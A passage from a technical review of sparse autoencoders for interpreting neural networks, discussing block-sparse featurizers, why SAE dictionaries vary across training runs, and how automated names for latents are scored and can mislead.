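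This check detects only very fine coverage. If latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity above 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them. With eight, the similarity is 0.71. The result is therefore compatible with the coarser dilution in Llama.

Estimates of the exponents do not settle the question either. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the frequency of latents fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and Michaud and colleagues infer from this that α is about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula the slope should be −(1 + α), so α would be negative, which would favour the discovery of new features. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of the underlying features.

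### What is identifiable if the unit is a subspace?

Treating the whole subspace as the unit avoids having to choose between equivalent sets of latents. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) does this with block-sparse featurizers, which are SAEs whose latents are grouped into small blocks. An input activates a few blocks, and the latents in an active block can take any value, positive or negative. As with dense codes, rotating the axes inside a block leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the activations change to match, so the axes are arbitrary. The rotation also leaves the subspace and the point within it unchanged. For the days of the week, the distances between days are therefore meaningful, even though each day's coordinates depend on the choice of axes.

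*Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (2011) gives the exact condition for uniqueness when the blocks are known. Every vector with at most k active blocks has a unique set of active blocks and a unique point in each if and only if nonzero points from up to 2k different blocks never add up to zero. This is the spark condition with subspaces in place of directions. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, (3, 8) had three codes. Treating the plane as a single block removes this ambiguity because the plane contains the point (3, 8) only once.

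The theory is more limited when the blocks are unknown. *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2011) treats inputs that each have one active block. It requires more vectors from each block than the block has directions, because otherwise one could not tell which vectors belong together. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that their group-based SAE recovers the right subspace with a single group, but again in an idealised model with a single feature.

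Blocks reproduced shapes much better than single latents did when several shapes were active at once. Fel and colleagues tested this with 128 shapes, half of them line segments, in 128 dimensions, with four active at a time. The best-matching block reproduced 93 to 97% of a shape's variation on average, compared with 53% for an SAE that could use as many latents as the shape has dimensions. On DINOv3, an image model, blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

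Fel and colleagues also reexamined the curve detectors of InceptionV1, neurons that each respond to curves at certain orientations. SAE latents fill some gaps between the neurons but still divide up the orientations. A single block responded to all of them. As the curve rotated, the block's contribution traced a closed loop, and 59% of the variation was in a component that goes around once per full turn of the curve. Fel and colleagues argue that the division into many SAE latents comes from the method, not the network. But the neurons also divide up the orientations, and the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The block may therefore be the best description of the information in the layer even if the next layer doesn't use it as a unit of computation.

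A block can also hold the wrong contents. Jerpelea and Ananthram found three-dimensional blocks that had merged up to three unrelated line segments. They also gave an SAE blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training failed to match them to the right shapes. Fel and colleagues expect blocks to fit language less well than images. In Mistral-7B, though, one of Dalili and Mahdavi's groups contained the complete ring of months in calendar order.

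### Do curves explain unstable dictionaries?

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAE latents differ between runs because each run covers the same shapes with a different but equally valid set of latents. This fits the finding that unstable latents span similar subspaces across seeds. They also compared SAEs of different designs. The latents had quite different directions, but the codes for points on a known shape had a similar structure. This is weak evidence for their explanation because, as they note, any SAE that reconstructs the points well must preserve their arrangement.

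A rough calculation suggests that rotation alone explains little of the disagreement between runs unless many of the shapes have at least four dimensions. Suppose each run represents a shape with a pair of opposite latents for each of d perpendicular axes, and the axes are rotated randomly between runs. In two dimensions, every latent still has a match in the other run at the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, because no direction is more than 45 degrees from the nearest axis. About 90% of latents have a match in three dimensions, 75% in four and just under half in six. Rotated circles and spheres therefore cannot by themselves lower the average match rate to 75%, the rate in the GPT-2 experiment with 96 runs. Curves could cause more disagreement if runs also differ in how many latents they use for each shape.

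Curves also make it hard to explain why stable latents in crowded regions matched one to one between runs on Pythia-70M. If each run placed patches at arbitrary positions along a curve, a patch would usually overlap with two patches in the other run. SAEs disagreed even on artificial data that contained no curves, so curves are at most one of several causes of disagreement.

The main alternative explanation is that training stops at a poor solution, and block-sparse featurizers can be used to test this. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten of them on the same artificial shapes with different seeds. A block is the right kind of unit for these shapes, so the choice of axes no longer matters. Most shapes were represented by the same kind of block in every run, but some had one block in some runs and two in others. Every shape had a single block in at least one run, so none was impossible to recover.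 When they changed the training so that overlapping blocks compete, the share of well-recovered shapes rose from 0.77 to 0.90. The data stayed the same, so training must have caused at least the failures that this change fixed.

The starting point also matters for real activations. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used labelled objects in photographs to guide the blocks of a featurizer for DINOv3. In one version, the labels influenced only the training loss. In the other, they also set the initial directions, and the weight of the label terms adapted during training. A language model compared the images that activated each block most strongly, without being told which version they came from. The coherence score was 68% for the first version and 93% for the second.

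On the other hand, Dalili and Mahdavi show that an L1 penalty favours extra latents even with perfect codes, so better optimisation would not remove them. Both causes are therefore real, but we don't know how much each contributes in a language model. One could measure this by taking two SAEs that cover the same subspace differently, swapping their latents for that subspace, and training each briefly. If the two sets are equally good, the loss should stay the same. If one run was stuck at a worse solution, its loss should fall once it has the other's latents. The pooled GPT-2 dictionary described earlier is a partial version of this test. It explained slightly less variance than an ordinary run, so it gives no sign that ordinary runs had missed a much better solution.

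## When can a feature be named, and does the name hold across inputs?

A latent can be named when a short description predicts which texts activate it, including texts that weren't used to write the description. Many latents meet this standard on text like the SAE's training data, but a name can fail on other kinds of text. Latents with mostly random directions can also have good names.

### How a latent gets its name

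An SAE can have a million latents, so researchers use language models to name them. The procedure of Korznikov and colleagues is typical:

1. Collect up to 15 of the texts on which the latent fires most strongly.
2. Have a language model write a short description of what these texts share, such as "math expressions".
3. Assemble 100 test texts: 50 that activate the latent at varying strengths, and 50 random ones that do not.
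4. Give the description to a second language model and ask it which of the test texts activate the latent.
5. Report the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 0.5.

Researchers call this kind of test detection. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the language model judges whether they fit the description. In simulation, the model predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

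A description's score depends partly on which model writes the description and how researchers test it. *DECODE* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures in this process, uses three independent descriptions of each latent and scores each in three ways. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found a correlation of 0.71 between detection and fuzzing scores for 56 latents. It also introduced intruder detection, which needs no description. A judge sees several texts that activate the latent and one that does not, and has to pick out the one that does not. Language models and people tended to succeed on the same latents. The strongest activations were the easiest to interpret, so a description based on them may fit weaker activations less well.

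### Precision and sensitivity

A name can be wrong because the latent fires on texts that do not fit the name, or because it fails to fire on texts that do. Precision is the share of activating texts that fit the name, and sensitivity is the share of fitting texts that activate the latent. The table gives made-up counts for a latent named "dogs".

| | About dogs | Not about dogs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
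| Latent fires | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Latent does not fire | 105 | 9,795 | 9,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The precision is 95/100 = 0.95, but the sensitivity is only 95/200 = 0.475. A detection test would barely reveal this low sensitivity. Suppose the test uses 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random texts that don't. About 47.5 texts in the first group are about dogs, but only about 0.5 in the second, because dogs are a rare topic. A judge who applied the name perfectly would therefore score about 0.97, even though the latent misses more than half of all texts about dogs.

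Some papers swap these terms because they treat the description, not the latent, as the predictor. In a critique described by *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a description's precision is the share of matching tokens that activate the latent, called sensitivity here. Its recall is the share of the latent's activations that it accounts for, called precision here.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated descriptions tend to have high recall and low precision: they cover the texts that activate the latent, but also many that don't. For example, if a latent fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", the description "the name Tom" is too broad, but it can still get a perfect score on a dataset where "Tom" always follows "Hello". In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn descriptions into search patterns and compared the matches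 with the latents' activations. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

### Do similar texts activate the latent?

Low sensitivity can mean that the name is too broad or that the latent is unreliable. To separate the two, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left out the name altogether:

1. They searched 2 million tokens for texts that activate a latent and kept 15 short excerpts, each with up to ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
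2. They showed the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for new texts that share their common traits and vary in the same ways.
3. They measured the share of ten new texts on which the latent fired.

This works only if the new texts resemble the old ones. In a blind test, people compared 102 texts with the excerpts for a latent. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of the real examples that did activate it. They rated every text written for a different latent as weakly related or unrelated. The comparison is rough because there were only 24 real examples, but most failures clearly didn't happen because the texts were off-topic.

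The researchers examined an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the well-named latents failed to activate on at least half of the texts they seemed to cover. Eight had a sensitivity of zero, although for three of them this may be because the key word came at the start of the new texts, with no context before it.

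Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents fire, and it appeared in seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to prevent absorption. At any given width, sensitivity was higher when more latents could be active at once.

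Absorption could explain both trends, because a wider SAE has more specific latents and allowing more latents to be active reduces the pressure to absorb. But Tian and colleagues did not test this.

These averages include only latents that fired on at least 15 texts in the sample and on at least 90% of their own shortened excerpts. The second requirement excluded 51% of latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. Latents that fire rarely or depend on a long context may have quite different sensitivity.

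### Descriptions that are too broad or wrong

Tian and colleagues also noticed that adding an automated description to the examples made the generated texts less likely to activate the latent. They suspect that such descriptions are sometimes too general.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, give examples from Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions of SAE latents. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a description about coding syntax and web development, but a text about HTML written to fit this description did not activate it. Their method described the latent as tracking the programming language Dart, and a text about Dart activated it more strongly than any text on record. A latent in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on film titles containing "Hates" had a Neuronpedia description about verbs.

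SAEExplainer is a language model that receives a latent's direction and writes a description. He and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. The model writes several descriptions of the same latent.
2. A second model writes texts to fit each description.
3. The researchers run these texts through the original network and record the highest activation that each description produced.
4. They train the model to prefer the description with the highest activation over a weaker one.

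The SAEExplainer evaluation covered two layers of each of three models and measured how reliably texts written from a latent's description activate that latent. Depending on the model and layer, Neuronpedia's default descriptions scored between 16% and 38%, descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 19% and 56%, and SAEExplainer's between 27% and 58%.

By comparison, Tian and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of at least 85% when a model worked from examples. The numbers are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different SAEs and Tian and colleagues excluded many latents. Still, the gap suggests that many failures come from the description rather than the latent.

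Training on the highest activation can also cause the opposite error, because a description of one narrow trigger will score best even if the latent fires on many other things. The description of the Dart latent, for example, mentions a particular file and a particular class, so it may be too narrow. It is therefore important to also check how many of the latent's activations a description covers.

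### What a high score can hide

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that a rule can do well on some fuzzing tests without using the description. In tests stored on Neuronpedia for latents of GPT-2 small, texts that do not activate the latent have 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 for texts that do. A rule that only counts marks, and was given the number of marks in the non-activating texts, was right 96.9% of the time. Language models that had read the description were right 83.8% of the time. On 500 other latents, a rule without that information still beat the language models, by 90.2% to 84.4%.

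Chen found no evidence that the language models were relying on the number of marks. The descriptions also contain real information. In a simulation test on ordinary text, predictions correlated with the actual activations at 0.33 when the model saw the correct description and at 0.01 when it saw one for a different latent. But an accuracy of 84% is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the description can reach 90%. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best such rule next to every interpretability score. The result does not show that published rankings of SAEs are wrong, though *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that scores of this kind often differ too little between designs to support a ranking.

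### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs do when training cannot freely change some of their parts. They used three designs:

- In the frozen decoder, all directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights keep their random starting values. The SAE learns only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent fires.
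- In the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder learns freely, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

They trained these designs and ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. Their main comparison uses layer 12 of Gemma and the best of the three restricted designs on each test.

| Test | Best restricted design | Fully trained SAE |
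|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 (soft-frozen decoder) | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.69 (frozen decoder) | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 (soft-frozen decoder) | 0.72 |

No single restricted design did this well on all three tests. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on sparse probing, and the frozen decoder scored 0.55 on causal editing. Even the frozen decoder in this comparison used some information about the data, because its random directions had the same covariance as real activation vectors.

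The soft-frozen SAE's high interpretability score is less surprising than it looks, because a naming test depends only on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and the encoder of a soft-frozen SAE learns freely. The score therefore shows that the test is insensitive to the decoder direction, not that latents with random firing patterns are easy to name. The frozen encoder comes closer to testing whether such latents are easy to name, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

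In the causal editing test, the SAE encodes a token such as "Paris", a learned mask selects some of the latents, and researchers replace their activations with those for "Tokyo". The model should then continue the text as if Paris were in Japan but its people still spoke French. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others unchanged.

An edit with no effect would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. In Llama 3 8B and in layer 19 of Gemma, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the similar scores of the restricted designs mean little there. The probing results for Llama are more informative. With BatchTopK, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.75 and the fully trained one 0.77.

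Across all layers and designs, the trained SAE significantly outperformed the restricted designs in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so the results do not show that the restricted designs generally match it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

### How random is a direction with a similarity of 0.8?

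One can object that the soft-frozen decoder has a good deal of room to learn. A direction of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u freely, so if a true feature is perpendicular to r, the latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

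Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but this does not rule out a partial match. Among 73,728 random starting directions, the closest to any given feature typically has a similarity of about 0.09 to it. Training could then raise the similarity to roughly 0.67, just below the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

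Stricter limits put the objection to the test. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma, with starting directions drawn uniformly at random.

| Lowest allowed similarity to the start | Largest possible learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
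| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The objection fails for sparse probing, which is no worse with frozen directions than with a learned component of 0.6. This is as expected, since a probe uses the latent's activation and not the decoder direction. The objection is stronger for causal editing, where the score without the learned component falls most of the way to 0.5, the level of an edit with no effect. Editing therefore depends on learned directions, though a small learned component is enough. The researchers did not report interpretability under the stricter limits.

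Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also learn mostly through small changes to their random starting directions. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had barely moved, and it ended at 0.86. But such small changes cannot account for latents that recur across independent runs. If two runs add the same component of size 0.6 to different random starting directions, the resulting latents have a similarity of about 0.6² = 0.36. The stable latents in GPT-2 had similarities of 0.7 or more across runs, so they must have moved much further.

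### Models with random weights

Another check is to train the SAE as usual but randomise the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In some versions they replaced all the weights, and in another they kept the trained embeddings, the input vectors that represent each token. As a control, they kept the trained model but fed it fresh noise in place of every token's embedding.

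One study named 100 latents from each SAE and scored the names with fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and the control's scores were close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was larger in small models.

The control helps explain the result because it uses fresh noise for every token, which leaves no consistent vector for an SAE to find. A random network still gives each token its own consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent that fires only on one word. A name such as "the word 'however'" would then be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned.

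Heap and colleagues tested whether latents were of this simple kind by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. Latents from randomised models usually fired on one token or a few. In trained models, the activity spread over more tokens in later layers, which is expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. Latents from trained and randomised models therefore do differ, but the average naming score does not reflect the difference. Comparing training runs is a more sensitive test, since few latents were stable across SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights.

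### Does the name hold on new kinds of text?

Even a name with high precision and sensitivity may fit only the kind of data on which researchers tested it. In the GPT-2 test described earlier, Dorrell's work on optimal dictionaries examined an SAE trained on English web text. On English text, no latent fired only when another was also on, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code.

In the French and German cases, one latent of each pair responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique", and the other responds to a point of English grammar, such as the use of "as" and "like". On web text, the two almost never fire together. For one pair, the foreign-word latent was off in 2,115 of the 2,129 cases where the grammar latent fired. On French text, the foreign-word latent fires so widely that it is on whenever the grammar latent is. The name "foreign words"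 arguably still fits, since the words are foreign to English, but the latent no longer picks out anything unusual.

The change is more drastic in code. One latent fires on islands and beaches in web text, such as "Sapelo Island". In Python code, it fires on the spaces that indent nested lines. The other latent in the pair fires on stray spaces in prose and on indentation in general. Using the first latent to find texts about islands would work well on news articles but not on code.

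There are at least two possible causes. GPT-2 may use nearly the same direction for two features that rarely occur in the same text, in which case the direction has no single meaning in the network itself. Alternatively, the SAE may be inaccurate on activation vectors unlike those in its training data. Dorrell's test cannot distinguish between these causes.

Names can also fail to carry over between layers. Dorrell applied the same SAE, trained on layer 8, to layer 6. One latent fired on 6 to 38% of tokens near the start of a text at layer 8, but on all of them at layer 6.

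Dorrell suggests using the rule as a quick check of whether an SAE still fits a new dataset. An SAE can pass this check even if the names of its latents no longer hold, because the check covers only latents that fire on more than 0.5% of tokens, and a latent could change its meaning completely without becoming nested inside another. The right name can vary even within one kind of text. The context-binding latents, for example, follow a different topic in each document. Anyone who names a latent should therefore say which data they tested the name on.

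### What interventions add

None of the naming tests above shows what a latent does. A name such as "French" suggests that the model uses the latent to represent the language of a text, and checking this requires changing the latent. There are three things to look for:

- Necessity means that the behaviour disappears when one removes the latent. The model might stop replying in French, for example.
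- Sufficiency means that switching the latent on produces the behaviour in texts that would not otherwise show it.
- Specificity means that other behaviours stay the same.

Barez and colleagues treat necessity and sufficiency as basic concepts of causal inference, but testing either one alone can mislead. Removing a dog latent to test necessity may have no effect on texts about labradors if a labrador latent has absorbed the dog component, even though the model uses a dog feature. Adding a mixture of "French" and "question" to test sufficiency may make the model reply in French, even though the mixture is not a feature. A test of specificity would catch this second mistake, because the model would also treat the text as a question.

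Specificity can distinguish between sets of axes that reconstruct the data equally well. Suppose a model represents a city's country along (1, 0) and its language along (0, 1), with negative activations allowed, and places Paris at (1, 1) and Tokyo at (−1, −1). On the true axes, copying only the first activation from Tokyo to Paris gives (−1, 1), which changes the country to Japan and leaves the language as French. On the diagonal axes, the two cities differ only along (1, 1)/√2, so copying that activation changes both the country and the language, and copying the other changes neither. The causal editing score would be 1 for the true axes and 0.5 for the diagonal axes.

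Korznikov and colleagues used a more lenient test than this example, because their mask can combine any of 73,728 latents. A good score shows that some set of latents can make the intended change, but not that each latent in the set represents its own property. This may be why the soft-frozen decoder did so well. A stricter test would choose a single latent by its name before the experiment and then measure all three effects.

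A name can also describe a latent's effect on the model's output instead of when the latent fires. He et al. scored how well each description predicts this effect. SAEExplainer beat Neuronpedia's default descriptions on this measure in all six layers, although its training reward was based only on activation. So better descriptions of when a latent fires also tend to be better descriptions of its effect.

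### Good names for two different dictionaries

A feature can be unique without having a name. The artificial features that a TopK SAE recovered almost perfectly were random directions with no meaning, so nobody could have named them.

A feature can have a good name without being unique. Some well-named latents appear in only one training run, and two different dictionaries can both have perfect names. Suppose every text is either French or English and either a question or a statement, and each property always has the same strength. One dictionary has latents for "French", "English", "question" and "statement", with two active on each text. The other has latents for "French question", "French statement", "English question" and "English statement", with one active on each text. Both reconstruct every activation vector exactly, and every latent in both has a name with perfect precision and sensitivity.

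The sparsity rule favours the second dictionary because it has fewer active latents, but this doesn't show which features the network uses. A more informative test would be to replace the French direction with the English one in both a question and a statement. If later layers treat language as a single property, the replacement should affect the output's language in the same way in both cases and leave everything else unchanged. If they respond to each combination of language and sentence type separately, the effect could differ between the two.
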